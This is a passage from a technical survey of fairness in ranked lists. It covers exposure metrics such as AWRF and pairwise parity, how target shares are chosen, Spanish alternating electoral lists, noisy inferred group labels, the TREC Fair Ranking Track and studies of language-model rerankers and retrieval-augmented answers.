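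Keeping the sign removes much of the problem. As the earlier proof showed, on a list that contains the whole population, a group's share of exposure minus its target is a fixed multiple of the difference in average exposure. On such lists it therefore satisfies the same properties, including showing which group is disadvantaged. But minimising this signed gap would push the group to the bottom of the list, so an operator can minimise the distance instead and report the signed gap alongside it.

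A similar explanation applies to AWRF, which can respond less to a change near the top than to one lower down. In Schumacher and colleagues' counterexample, six candidates alternate between men and women, with a man first, and the women's target is 44% of the exposure. Under logarithmic weights, the women start with 42.9%. Swapping the candidates at ranks 3 and 4 raises this to 45.0%, which overshoots the target by almost as much as the original ranking fell short, so the score barely changes. Swapping those at ranks 5 and 6 instead moves less exposure but clearly improves the score, because it brings the women's share to 43.8%.

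Another of their properties requires that, for long lists drawn from a larger population, a list whose bottom half is all women score higher than a list with a single woman in first place. AWRF fails this when the target is 10%. On a list of 100, the single woman has 5% of the exposure and the 50 women at the bottom have 38%, so the list with one woman is closer to the target. This result follows from the 10% target, though someone who wants as many women as possible on the list would object to it.

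The failures of the relevance-based measures are harder to justify. Schumacher and colleagues added the same constant to every relevance score in rankings of Wikipedia articles, which left the order of the articles and the differences between their scores unchanged. Yet the values of all four relevance-based measures changed. For two of the five example queries, the result changed from favouring the protected group to disadvantaging it. Parity measures avoid this problem because they do not use relevance scores.

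Pairwise parity has the best record on these properties, but it requires a ranking of the whole population. Anyone the search did not retrieve has no rank to compare, so an auditor who can see only 100 of a site's 1,000 candidates cannot calculate the full score. Even with a complete ranking, the score would miss a gap confined to the first few places. An auditor worried about a small minority could use pairwise parity to check for exclusion across the whole list, then measure the group's share of attention using a curve that fits how the site's users view the list.

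## What share a group is owed, and who counts as a member

Every measure of representational parity compares a group's share with a target, which has to be chosen separately. *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments* (Kırnap, Diaz and colleagues, 2021) describes three common choices: equal shares for all groups, each group's share of the collection, and its share of the items relevant to the query. Another option is the group's share of a population outside the system, such as everyone who works in an occupation.

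### One search, four targets

In a hypothetical example, a recruiter searches a job site for data analysts in one city. The site has 400 matching profiles, 120 of which belong to women. Employers would consider 80 of these people suitable, including 20 women. Women make up 45% of the data analysts working in the city.

| Target | Women's share | Women in the first 20 places |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 10 |
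| Share of the collection | 30% | 6 |
| Share of relevant candidates | 25% | 5 |
| Share of the city's data analysts | 45% | 9 |

A first page with six women meets the collection target exactly. It has one woman more than the relevance target, three fewer than the city target and four fewer than the equal target.

The ranker can meet any of the four targets on the first page without listing anyone unsuitable, because the site has 20 suitable women. On longer lists, equal shares use up the suitable women at rank 40, the city target at about rank 44 and the collection target at about rank 67. Past those points, the ranker must either miss its target or place unsuitable women above suitable men. The relevance target doesn't use up the suitable women until rank 80, where the suitable men run out too.

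A population target also requires choosing the outside population, which could be the city's working data analysts, everyone with the right qualifications or all adults. Women's share of each may differ. The organisers of TREC's Fair Ranking Track have compromised by averaging a relevance target with a population target, which would give women 35% here, or seven places.

### Equality and accurate depiction

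Equal shares rest on the premise that groups have equal claims, whatever their size. But people get jobs as individuals, and equal totals would give each of the 120 women, on average, more than twice as much exposure as each of the 280 men. The target shares also depend on how the site divides people into groups. If it splits the men into younger and older, each of the three groups is owed a third, and men's combined target rises from a half to two thirds.

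A defender of equal shares can reply that the person using a list sometimes has a stronger claim than the people on it. Someone who searches for arguments about a new law may be best served by equal space for both sides, even if one side has written far more. That is a good reason for equal shares among viewpoints, but it does little to justify them in hiring.

The collection target treats a ranking as a sample that should resemble the pool it comes from. For image search, the outside population may be the better reference, because people who search for pictures of nurses want to know about nurses. Critics of accurate depiction object that it can help perpetuate inequality, for instance by suggesting to boys that nursing is not for them. Defenders reply that an evenly split page would mislead anyone who took it as information, with nothing on the page to warn them.

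In hiring, a more practical objection is that the collection of candidates may itself be skewed. Saxena, Fletcher and Pechenizkiy (2021), in *How Fair is Fairness-aware Representative Ranking and Methods for Fair Ranking*, criticise LinkedIn's rule on this ground, because it sets each group's target share from the site's own members who match the search. In their example, 15 people qualify for a job, ten from one group and five from another. All ten members of the larger group join the site, but only the two strongest members of the smaller group do. A representative ranking of all 15 would put those two at ranks 2 and 5. On the site, their group makes up only 2 of 12 candidates, so the same rule puts them at ranks 4 and 10. The second of them misses the top six because the other three qualified members of her group did not join.

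Saxena and colleagues suggest ranking everyone who qualifies and then deleting those who are not on the site. This would restore both candidates to their original ranks, but the site would need information about people who never joined. The method also would not guarantee the group its full share. If the second- and fourth-strongest members had joined instead, only one of them would be in the top six after the deletion. To keep two places for the group, the site would have to promote the fourth-strongest over someone who ranks above her in the full list of 15.

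If women are 45% of a city's data analysts but only 30% of the matching profiles on LinkedIn, a ranking that gives them 30% of the exposure reproduces the site's underrepresentation of women for every recruiter. LinkedIn can answer, as Sapiezynski and colleagues do, that outside figures rarely exist for narrow searches, but that justifies the 30% baseline only on grounds of convenience.

### Merit and past injustice

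The relevance target rewards merit, and people who disagree about it mostly disagree about whether to trust the measurements. Zehlike and colleagues use a framework from Friedler and colleagues that separates people's true qualities, such as intelligence and grit, from the qualities a system can measure, such as test scores and school grades, and from the decisions that follow. Nobody can observe the true qualities directly, so the data alone cannot show how accurate the measurements are, and people have to make an assumption about their accuracy.

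The two worldviews described earlier are the extreme assumptions. Under "what you see is what you get", the 20 women and 60 men whom employers consider suitable are in fact the suitable ones, and women are owed 25%. Under "we're all equal", the same proportion of men and women on the site are suitable. Women would then make up 24 of the 80 suitable people, so employers have overlooked four of them, and the relevance target equals the collection target. Neither assumption explains why women are only 30% of the profiles.

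A gap in scores can also have more than one cause. The survey cites average scores on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admission test, in 2015: 598 for Asian students, 534 for white students, 457 for Latino students and 428 for Black students. The test might understate what some students can do. It might also correctly measure their present skills after years of unequal schooling. A better test would correct the understatement but not the effects of unequal schooling.

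Philosophers disagree about which of these problems a selection process should address to provide equality of opportunity. Zehlike and colleagues describe four accounts, and each implies a different way of filling the recruiter's first page.

- **Formal equality of opportunity** asks only that the best-qualified candidate win, judged on relevant qualifications. It supports sorting by relevance, or the relevance target if the list must reflect groups at all.
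- **Formal-plus equality** also requires that the test itself not favour the privileged. If some students can pay for coaching, their scores overstate their potential and other students' scores understate it. The relevance target is then acceptable only after someone corrects the scores.
- **Luck egalitarianism** compares people with others in similar circumstances, since nobody deserves credit for the circumstances they were born into. A ranker can apply it by sorting each group separately and taking the best from each. The top 5% of each group on the job site would be 6 women and 14 men, which matches the collection target.
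- **Rawls's fair equality of opportunity** holds that equally talented people should have equal prospects over their lives. It allows a selection that looks unfair today if it makes future competitions fairer, and it can support the population target when unequal chances have kept women off the site.

The population target is the most natural choice for someone who wants to correct past injustice. The hardest objection is that it may harm and help the wrong people. A man who drops from rank 18 to rank 25 probably did nothing to exclude women. The women who rise already have strong profiles and may have suffered less than those who never entered the field.

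One answer is that his original rank was partly a product of the exclusion, because he faced fewer competitors than he would have in a fairer world, so he loses an advantage he had no special right to. On the Rawlsian view, the women's new places also matter because a job now provides the experience that the next employer will ask for. Both answers depend on why women are scarce on the site. If they are scarce because they are happier in their current jobs, there is no injustice for the ranking to correct. If exclusion has also kept women out of the occupation, even 45% is too low.

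### Whether relevance can stand for worthiness

Even if one accepts the merit premise, relevance scores may not measure merit. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* points out that researchers developed relevance to make results useful to searchers, then reused it as a measure of what ranked people deserve. What is useful to a searcher can differ from what a ranked person deserves. For example, an employer benefits from seeing applicants who will stay for years, while an applicant benefits from being seen by employers who are likely to hire. A score trained on employers' clicks reflects only the employers' interests.

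The paper proposes five criteria that relevance scores should meet before anyone uses them to divide exposure:

- **Credibility:** worthier items get higher scores.
- **Consistency:** the scores settle down as the system receives more data.
- **Stability:** the scores change little when the system is retrained with different random settings.
- **Comparability:** if one item or group is twice as worthy as another, its score is twice as high.
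- **Availability:** every item has an unbiased score.

The researchers tested scores inferred from clicks, the most common source of relevance data on large sites. They used three sets of 50,000 items, two synthetic and one of Wikimedia articles for a single query. Simulated users were more likely to click items that were relevant or near the top. The researchers then trained a ranking model on the clicks, correcting for position, and compared its scores with the true relevance labels over ten runs.

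The scores met the first three criteria on all three datasets. Comparability held for groups but not for individual items, where the correlations between inferred and true relevance were 0.09, 0.23 and 0.27, below the researchers' minimum of 0.3. These low correlations are compatible with credibility because the typical score rose with each grade of true relevance, while the scores for different grades overlapped heavily. The scores failed the availability criterion because their distribution did not match that of the true labels.

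The availability test is weak evidence because it compared continuous scores with labels that had two or five grades, which made a mismatch almost certain. The good result for groups is also weak evidence, because both synthetic datasets gave the two groups equal relevance by construction and the groups in the Wikimedia data differed by only 4%. None of the simulated users was prejudiced, so the study did not test the case that most worries critics of the relevance target. It also assumed that the true labels were proportional to worthiness, which is the link in dispute.

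Replacing true scores with inferred ones changed the measured fairness of exposure between groups only slightly. On one synthetic dataset, the ratio between the groups' exposure per unit of relevance went from 3.42 to 3.41. When the researchers made the groups unequal in size, the difference reached about 0.1 in either direction, and some systems looked fairer than they were. The low correlations are a more serious problem for definitions such as equity of attention, which divide exposure between individuals.

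### Electoral lists

Spanish law sets a target share for a ranked list. Each party presents an ordered list of candidates for Congress, and if it wins three seats in a province, the first three people on the list take them. The number of seats a party will win is unknown in advance, so a fair list needs balance in every prefix that might be elected.

A 2007 Spanish law required each sex to make up at least 40% of a party's list. According to an instruction from the national electoral board, the Junta Electoral Central (2007), the same minimum applied within each block of five places, and a final block of fewer than five had to be as balanced as possible. Each full block therefore had two or three women. This is stricter than FA\*IR with a target of 0.4, which requires only one member of the protected group in the first five places.

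But the rule did not control the order within a block. A party could put three men first in every five places, leaving women in ranks 4, 5, 9 and 10. Since August 2024, a law published in Spain's official gazette (BOE, 2024) has required men and women to alternate down the whole list, including the substitutes. Spaniards call this a zipper list. The table shows how many women a party would elect under each rule if it placed men as high as the rule allows.

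| Seats won | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 40% in each block of five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Alternating list | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The law's preamble cites election results as the reason for the change. Women won 44.3% of the seats in Congress in 2023, almost the same as in 2019, and 23 of Spain's 54 seats in the European Parliament in 2019. The lists were closer to balance than the people elected from them. Alternation should narrow that difference, but the law does not specify which sex comes first. A party that puts a man at the top of every list and wins one seat in each of ten provinces will still elect ten men. LinkedIn's rule also allows the same group to come first in every list.

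More than fifty deputies from the conservative Popular Party challenged Spain's 2007 quota rule. Critics argued that it interfered with parties' freedom of association. The Constitutional Court upheld the rule in 2008, with one dissent, and found that it made equality effective in political representation. For similar reasons, the court upheld a regional law on alternating lists in 2011.

The precedent supports a fixed target for public office, where citizens of both sexes have an equal claim to govern and there is no relevance score. It applies less well to search, because a party that is short of women can recruit some before it submits its list, while a search engine can only reorder the people it has. Spanish law also makes allowances for small pools. It exempts towns with up to 3,000 residents, and in towns with between 3,000 and 5,000 it requires only that each sex make up 40% to 60%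 of the list, in any order.

Zehlike and colleagues warn that adjusting a ranking at the point of decision could invite a legal challenge in the United States. They cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a promotion exam because of racial disparities in them.

Alternation also requires every candidate to count as either a man or a woman. After a party asked how to place non-binary candidates, the Junta Electoral Central (2025) ruled that the label must match the sex on the candidate's national identity card. A statement about gender identity or expression cannot replace it, but a candidate who has legally changed their registered sex counts under the new one. The ruling makes the lists easy to check, but it gives non-binary candidates a label they reject.

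### When the label is a guess

Many operators of search systems don't know their users' race or gender, and in some settings the law limits what they can collect. Some infer these labels from names or photographs, as the researchers did in the study of dating profiles.

Labelling errors can leave a group with less than its target share. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates belong to a minority. A tool correctly labels 8 of them but also gives the minority label to 9 of the other 90 people, so only 8 of the 17 people with the label belong to the group. A re-ranker with a 10% target reserves two of the first 20 places for people with that label. If the errors are unrelated to the candidates' scores, real members get an average of 0.9 of the reserved places, and unrecognised members get another 0.4 of the remaining places. The group ends up with about 7% of the list instead of 10%, although an audit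 using the same labels would show that the ranking met its target. If the wrongly labelled people have higher scores than the real members, they take the reserved places first and the shortfall grows.

Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, measured such effects with five real tools. Three guess race from names, one guesses gender from names, and one guesses both from photographs. The tools often classified members of minorities as white. The researchers used the guesses to re-rank lists of 3,251 chess players, 3,308 startup founders and 1,115 equestrians with an algorithm that LinkedIn engineers published but did not deploy. They compared the results with re-rankings based on better labels, which were people's stated gender from the source websites and their race as judged by three crowdworkers from a photograph.

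The algorithm brought each group close to its target when it used the better labels. The chess rankings were much less fair with inferred labels, and one was less fair than the original order. For that ranking, the tool had labelled 15 white men and two Asian men as Hispanic, and three Hispanic men as white. Places meant for Hispanic men went to other people, and Hispanic men ended up with a smaller share than before the re-ranking. Among the founders, all five people the tools labelled as Hispanic men were white or Asian. One tool also missed three high-scoring Black men, so the algorithm moved two low-scoring Black men to very high ranks to make up the apparent shortage.

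The equestrian rankings were closer to the ideal on average, but Asian men remained under-represented with most of the tools. Ranking quality barely changed in any of the three studies, so an operator who monitored only quality would not notice the failure. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that developers should not use inferred labels in fair ranking unless the labels are extremely accurate.

### Using probabilities instead of labels

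The Viable-Λ test already works with probabilities of group membership, often called soft labels. Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022), in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, use them to produce a ranking. Their ranker adds up the probabilities over the first k candidates, which gives the expected number of members there, and requires

Σ P(i) ≤ U(k) · (1 + slack(k)), summed over the candidates in the first k positions,

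where P(i) is candidate i's probability of belonging to the group and U(k) is the most members that the fairness rule allows. It then looks for the most useful ranking that meets this condition for every group and every k.

The slack is necessary because the actual number of group members can differ from the expected number. Suppose every candidate is equally likely to be a man or a woman, and nothing else is known. However the ranker orders the list, one sex will fill at least seven of the first ten places about a third of the time. One sex will fill at least 70 of the first 100 places in fewer than one in 10,000 lists. Mehrotra and Vishnoi prove that for equal representation, the unavoidable relative error in the first k places shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k, and that no method can do much better. Soft labels are therefore least reliable at the very top of the list, where representation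 matters most.

The test used lists of 25, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means equal numbers from every group at each fifth rank. In the synthetic data, 40% of the people labelled as minority members were from the majority, while 10% of the majority labels were wrong. The method scored 0.81 with soft labels, and a ranking with no fairness rule scored 0.75. Three earlier fair-ranking methods, including LinkedIn's and Singh and Joachims's, did worse than the ranking with no fairness rule, scoring 0.68 or less under strict settings, because they treated each person's most likely label as certain.

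The gains on real data were smaller. Soft labels scored 0.81 on Google's image results for occupations, against at most 0.77 for the three earlier methods. On the chess players from Ghosh and colleagues' study, soft labels scored 0.67, against about 0.61, and every method beat the unadjusted ranking. This does not contradict the earlier finding for chess, which used a different name tool and a target based on each group's share of the players.

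These experiments support the method better than its formal guarantee does. The proof allows so much slack that one group could fill every place on a list of 25. The researchers used a much smaller slack, chosen by rule of thumb. The proof also assumes that the probabilities are correct, but in the chess data they were far off. Only 31% of the players with an estimated probability above 75% of being non-white men were labelled that way. The method still did best on that data, so it seems to tolerate some error.

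An auditor can also pay for accurate labels on a sample. Kırnap and colleagues make items near the top more likely to be sampled, then weight each labelled item by the inverse of its chance of selection. An item with a 50% chance counts twice, and one with a 5% chance counts 20 times. The estimate of a group's share is then right on average. This works for checking a ranking but not for repairing one, because a re-ranker needs a label or a probability of group membership for every item it might move.

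Even with accurate labels, there is still a choice between how people identify and how others perceive them. Ghosh and colleagues note that Airbnb uses perceived race when it looks for discrimination by hosts, because hosts act on what they perceive. Perceived membership also suits the goal of accurate depiction, which concerns what viewers see. Someone who wants to correct past injustice has more reason to ask people how they identify, but some will refuse, and those with the most to fear from misuse of the data may be the most likely to.

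### People who belong to several groups

A ranking can meet its targets for sex and for race and still leave out everyone in a combined group. Suppose half of a pool is female, half is Black, and the two traits are independent. A top ten of five white women and five Black men has the right number of women and of Black candidates, but no Black women.

Setting a target for each combination prevents this. If each combination's share of the list matches its share of the collection, the same is true of every larger group, because the larger group's share is the sum of its parts. Equal shares can instead give a larger group more than its share of the collection. Mehrotra and Vishnoi gave a quarter of the places to each of four combinations of sex and race among the chess players, so the two non-white combinations together were owed half of the list, although only 18% of the players were non-white.

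Combining attributes quickly multiplies the number of groups. Three categories of gender, three of race and two of disability make 18 groups, which cannot all appear in a top ten. Labels also become less reliable, because a tool that infers both race and gender can get either one wrong.

Separate targets for sex and race can cause a less visible harm even when every combination of the two appears on the list. Zehlike and colleagues describe research finding that a ranker that maximises total scores under such targets may pass over especially strong candidates from historically disadvantaged combinations. A Black woman counts towards both targets, but the ranker can also meet them with a white woman and a Black man, and it chooses whichever set of people has the highest total score. The list then meets both targets, but the best Black women may lose more than the best members of other groups.

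## Scoring search systems and language models for representation (2019–2026)

To compare rankers, researchers need to run them on the same queries and score them the same way, as well as agree on a target and group labels. The Fair Ranking Track made such comparisons possible from 2019 to 2022 as part of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of shared tests for search systems. Researchers have since used its last data set to test language models that re-order search results or write answers from them.

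### From authors to Wikipedia articles

In 2019, Biega and colleagues had teams re-rank academic papers, and revealed which groups they would check only after the teams had submitted their rankings. They wanted systems that were fair under many definitions, but the systems did not achieve this. The order of the systems from fairest to least fair changed when the organisers grouped authors by citation record instead of by their countries' level of economic development.

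The organisers also doubted their relevance data. They counted a paper as relevant if someone had clicked on it, but searchers may favour papers by famous authors, and the track was meant to counteract this prestige effect.

The 2020 track used expected exposure, which compares a system's average exposure with that of an ideal policy. *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (Biega, Diaz and colleagues, 2021) describes a test that repeated each of 200 queries 100 times, so that a system could vary its order. The track measured unfairness as the distance between the groups' exposures and their targets. The 23 re-ranking systems scored between 0.43 and 1.07, where lower is better. The five best came from one team, which randomised its rankings, and they did well mostly because their exposure was less concentrated.

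In 2021 the track switched to helping volunteer editors find Wikipedia articles to improve. The groups were now the subjects of the articles instead of their authors. If articles about African women rarely appear on an editor's list, fewer of them get improved.

One task was to produce a single list of 1,000 articles for the coordinator of a Wikipedia project, and the other was to produce 100 lists of 50 articles for individual editors. Expected exposure suits the editors' lists, which can differ from one another. The organisers scored the coordinator's fixed list with a version of AWRF that measures how closely the groups' shares of attention match their target shares, with 1 as the best score.

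In *Overview of the TREC 2021 Fair Ranking Track*, Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues (2023) set each group's target exposure by averaging its share of the relevant articles with its share of the world population, for geography, or with an equal share, for gender. They explain that matching the groups' shares of the existing articles would reward a system for reproducing Wikipedia's biases, while equal exposure would ignore real differences in relevance. They chose an average because nobody knows what the shares would be in a world without bias.

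Under this compromise, if women are the subjects of 2% of the relevant biographies, their target is about 26%, and one of the 2022 queries had a target of this size. A ranker that picked relevant biographies at random would fall far short of it, and some projects may not have enough relevant articles about women to meet it in a long list. The organisers acknowledge that no ranking can make up for missing articles.

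### Computing a score by hand

Suppose a coordinator's list has five biographies, and only the fourth is about a woman. The others are about men. The track's weight for rank k is 1/log₂(max(k, 2)), which gives 1, 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43 for the five ranks, or 3.56 in total. The woman's share of attention is 0.50/3.56, or 14%. If 20% of the relevant biographies are about women, the target is halfway between 20% and 50%, or 35%.

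Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track*, give the formula for comparing the two. Let P be the actual shares, Q the target shares and M the average of P and Q. Then

AWRF = 1 − ½ · [D(P, M) + D(Q, M)],

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the earlier prefix measures. The bracketed sum, halved, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With base-2 logarithms it runs from 0, when the shares match, to 1, when they do not overlap at all.

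Here P is (0.14, 0.86), Q is (0.35, 0.65) and M is (0.245, 0.755), so

D(P, M) = 0.14 · log₂(0.14/0.245) + 0.86 · log₂(0.86/0.755) = 0.048

D(Q, M) = 0.35 · log₂(0.35/0.245) + 0.65 · log₂(0.65/0.755) = 0.040

AWRF = 1 − ½ · (0.048 + 0.040) = 0.956.

Women have less than half of their target share, yet the score is close to 1. The next table gives the score for other shares with the same target.

| Women's share of attention | AWRF (target 35%) |
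|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 |
| 6% | 0.90 |
| 14% | 0.96 |
| 20% | 0.98 |
| 35% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.98 |
| 100% | 0.56 |

A list with no women still scores 0.80, so small differences near the top of the scale can reflect large differences in representation. The Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence, spreads these values out more. Subtracting the distance from 1 would give the example list 0.79 instead of 0.96. AWRF scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same version.

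### Eight attributes at once

The 2021 TREC Fair Ranking Track scored fairness by continent and gender. In 2022, the organisers used eight attributes and treated every combination as a separate group, which produced more than 11 million groups, according to the *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track*. There were 21 categories for the subject's region, 21 for the region of the article's sources, 4 for gender, 33 for occupation, 4 each for first letter, article age and popularity, and 3 for the number of languages, with "unknown" counted as a category for some attributes.

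With so many groups, a short list cannot come close to its target. If the target were spread evenly over just 1,000 combinations and each article belonged to one of them, no list of ten articles could score above 0.04, because at least 990 combinations would have no articles. The real limit is higher, because the relevant articles cluster in common combinations and an article with several regions counts partly towards each. Even so, a score of 0.5 across 11 million groups isn't comparable to the same score across two.

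AWRF scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.83 in 2021 and from 0.44 to 0.52 in 2022. Because the 2022 scores covered more groups, the drop is weak evidence that systems became less fair. The larger number of groups may also explain the narrower range. In 2021, two runs from the same team had nearly equal relevance scores but AWRF scores of 0.66 and 0.83, so systems could differ considerably in representation when the track checked only two attributes.

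The official score multiplied AWRF by normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which measures ranking quality. In 2022, nDCG varied more than AWRF, so relevance had more influence on the final order. The winning run had an nDCG of 0.72 and an AWRF of 0.50. The system with the highest AWRF, 0.52, ranked by relevance alone.

In the editors' task, relevance had almost no influence on the order of the runs. Ranking the 11 runs by only the disparity term of expected exposure loss gives the same order as the full loss, and the run with the best relevance term came tenth.

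The organisers had anticipated part of this problem. They wrote in their instructions to participants that a system could score well on earlier measures by showing articles from the right groups, regardless of relevance. They planned to replace expected exposure loss with a measure that compares exposure article by article and counts only shortfalls, but expected exposure loss was still the official score in the published overview.

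### Rerankers that reason

A reranker is a model that re-orders the results of a quicker first search. Some recent rerankers are language models that write out a chain of reasoning before they judge relevance. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (Samuel, Van Durme and Yang, 2026) examines whether this reasoning changes how well groups are represented. It might lead a model to consider a query more broadly, or to justify its biases persuasively.

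The researchers compared three reasoning rerankers with three that don't reason, using the 2022 Wikipedia data. Each model re-ordered the top 500 articles from several first searches. Some searches used the track's keyword lists, and others used natural-language queries that another model had written from those keywords. The researchers also built a nearly perfect starting list from the relevance labels to test the rerankers when relevant articles were plentiful. They scored only the first ten results.

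The table shows two of the five starting lists. "BM25" is a standard keyword-matching formula, used here with the rewritten queries. The last column isolates gender by dividing the study's combined gender score by nDCG. The result is an average AWRF that gives more weight to queries with better relevance.

| Reranker | Reasons? | BM25: nDCG | BM25: AWRF | Near-perfect list: nDCG | Near-perfect list: AWRF | Near-perfect list: gender AWRF |
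|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting list) | – | 0.540 | 0.336 | 0.886 | 0.352 | 0.98 |
| RankZephyr | No | 0.760 | 0.338 | 0.972 | 0.353 | 0.93 |
| RankLLaMA | No | 0.526 | 0.337 | 0.825 | 0.345 | 0.98 |
| MonoT5 | No | 0.721 | 0.343 | 1.000 | 0.345 | 0.90 |
| ReasonRank | Yes | 0.712 | 0.338 | 1.000 | 0.350 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-Reranker | Yes | 0.617 | 0.337 | 0.923 | 0.350 | 0.97 |
| Rank1 | Yes | 0.721 | 0.344 | 0.996 | 0.348 | 0.94 |

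Across all the starting lists, nDCG ranged from 0.247 to 1.000, while AWRF stayed between 0.333 and 0.353. Samuel and colleagues conclude that reasoning neither improves nor harms fairness. They suggest this is because the models learned only to judge relevance, the articles often don't mention the attributes in question, and a reranker can't add articles that the first search missed.

The comparison between the two kinds of model is fairly convincing, since neither kind scores consistently higher in any column. The broader claim that reranking preserves fairness is weaker. The equivalence test treated differences of less than 0.05 as negligible, but all the AWRF scores in the study fell within a range of 0.02. With 11 million groups and only ten results, the score may barely be able to vary. The study did not include a list designed to maximise AWRF, so it is unclear how much higher a reranker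 could have scored.

The gender scores suggest real changes that aren't visible in the combined score. MonoT5 lowered the gender score of the near-perfect list from 0.98 to 0.90. In the two-group example with a 35% target, that would correspond to women's share falling from 20% to 6%. The drop could have another cause, such as over-representation of women on some queries, and the published averages aren't enough to identify it. Whatever the cause, the 0.08 drop exceeds the study's margin of 0.05.

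Geography had the lowest scores of the eight attributes. For the query "basic overview of sailing and types of sailboats", seven of BM25's first ten articles were about American subjects, mostly boats. Rank1 moved up articles about boats from Indonesia, Palau and Portugal, but this is a single example, and the averages show no general gain. None of the prompts mentioned fairness, so the study doesn't show whether a reasoning model could balance groups if asked to.

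### When a language model reads the list

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds documents and a language model writes an answer from them. The user may never see the ranked list, in which case a group's visibility depends on which documents the model receives and which it uses.

Tikoo (2026), in *Towards FairRAG*, tested this with 4,800 Wikipedia biographies from the TREC data, half of them of women, covering 48 fields. Questions asked for role models or influential people in a field. A search system found 50 candidates, a ranker chose five, and the model gpt-4o-mini answered using the first 100 words of each article. The study compared four rankers in 80 trials each:

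- The standard ranker took the five most similar documents.
- The stochastic ranker drew documents at random, with better chances for those with higher relevance scores.
- The forced-exposure ranker aimed for about half women among the five, whatever their positions.
- The representative stochastic ranker also drew at random, but kept track of women's exposure as it filled the list and adjusted the chances towards 50%.

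| Ranker | Women's share of exposure | Women's share of cited sources | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.50% | 13.44% | 86.50% |
| Stochastic | 9.41% | 11.01% | 77.92% |
| Forced exposure | 29.21% | 35.08% | 87.50% |
| Representative stochastic | 52.29% | 63.02% | 61.00% |

The standard ranker gave women an eighth of the exposure even though they were half of the collection. Randomising the order did not help, because the random draws still favoured the documents with the highest scores. Only the representative ranker reached parity, and it had by far the lowest utility.

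Utility here measures how many of the people in the answer the model correctly cited from the documents it received. It doesn't show whether the answers were useful or the people influential. Tikoo attributes the fall in utility to the promotion of less relevant documents. The collection had an average of 50 women per field, so a shortage of women can't explain it, but a better first search might have found more suitable ones. Forced exposure more than doubled women's share without reducing utility, which also suggests that the fall depends on the method.

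The difference in exposure between the standard and representative rankers is highly significant (t = 14.5), and recalculating t from the printed averages and standard deviations gives the same value. Two other t values differ between the text and the tables, but neither discrepancy changes a conclusion. The significance means little because the representative ranker directly enforces the 50% target that the test measures. The results on citations and utility are more interesting, but they have no significance tests. The 80 trials also reuse four question templates, so they may be less independent than the test assumes.

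Tikoo concludes that representation in the answers follows representation in retrieval. The shares do rise together, but the prompt almost guaranteed this by restricting the model to naming people from the five documents. The link could be much weaker in a system that lets the model draw on its own knowledge.

### Position weights for a machine reader

In all four rows of the table, women's share of citations is higher than their share of exposure. Tikoo attributes this to models favouring some sources over others, depending on the source's position and the model's prior knowledge. The choice of weights could also explain the difference.

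The highest exposure share in the study is 72.27%, exactly what logarithmic weights give to women who hold the first three of five places. The study therefore evidently used these weights, which were designed for people reading down a page. But GPT-4o-mini received all five short documents at once, and two of the four questions asked for five people. It could have cited most of the documents, in which case citations would depend on how many women were among them rather than on their ranks.

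To show how much this matters, the following table compares the usual logarithmic weights with equal weights and with the weights of a hypothetical model that relies mostly on the first and last documents (30%, 15%, 10%, 15% and 30% of its attention).

| Places held by women | Logarithmic | Equal | Mostly first and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 49% | 40% | 45% |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 51% | 60% | 55% |
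| 4 and 5 | 28% | 40% | 45% |

Either of the first two arrangements meets a ranker's 50% target under logarithmic weights. If men tend to have the highest relevance scores, the ranker will often produce the second, with three women out of five. About 60% of citations would then be female, close to the 63% in the study. Similarly, women in the last two places would have 28% of the exposure but 40% of the documents, and forced exposure produced 29% and 35%. This explanation doesn't require the model to be biased toward women, but it remains a conjecture because Tikoo doesn't report how many of the five documents were about women.

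Human attention falls down a ranked list because people get tired, find what they want or don't scroll. None of these reasons applies to a model that processes its whole input. Position may still affect which documents the model uses, and the effect may differ by model, prompt and number of documents. An operator could measure this by giving the model the same documents in many random orders and recording how often it cites the document in each position. Those frequencies, scaled to sum to 1, could serve as the position weights in AWRF or in Singh and Joachims's constraint.

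Shuffling would also separate the effect of position from the effect of content. If a model cites biographies of men more often than biographies of women in the same positions, position weights alone will overstate women's visibility. The same problem arises when recruiters skip women's profiles, but an operator can rerun a model thousands of times with the order shuffled.

If the frequencies turn out to be nearly equal, the order within the input hardly matters, and representational parity can be measured by counting how many places each group gets in the relevant prefix, which is the set of documents that the model receives. The operator sets this cut-off, whereas with human readers an auditor has to guess where attention ends. In a system that passes five documents to the model, the sixth gets no attention. Exact parity between two groups is impossible for a single question in such a system,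 because five places can't be divided evenly. To reach parity over many questions, the operator would have to alternate between two and three women.

Human attention matters again when someone reads the answer. A model might cite three women and two men but describe the men first and at greater length. A full measure would need weights for the answer as well as for the model's input.

Researchers have begun to score answers directly. NTCIR, an evaluation series based in Japan, ran a task covering both web search and conversational search. The organisers gave participants a target distribution for each attribute and scored whole conversations for relevance and group fairness (Tao, Sakai and colleagues, *Overview of the NTCIR-18 FairWeb-2 Task*). But Sakai, Tao and Song (2025), in *Evaluating Group Fairness and Relevance in Conversational Search*, point out that the conversation measure lacked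 a clear user model, meaning an account of how people read the exchange, and propose an alternative based on the measure for web search.

### Prefix measures beyond search

The older counting measures are now also used for other kinds of ranking, including those in multi-criteria decision analysis, where an organisation scores options on several criteria and combines the scores. For example, an employer might rank staff for promotion by productivity, technical skill and attendance without being sure how much each should count. One established method, Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis (SMAA), ranks the staff under thousands of random weightings and records how often each person gets each rank.

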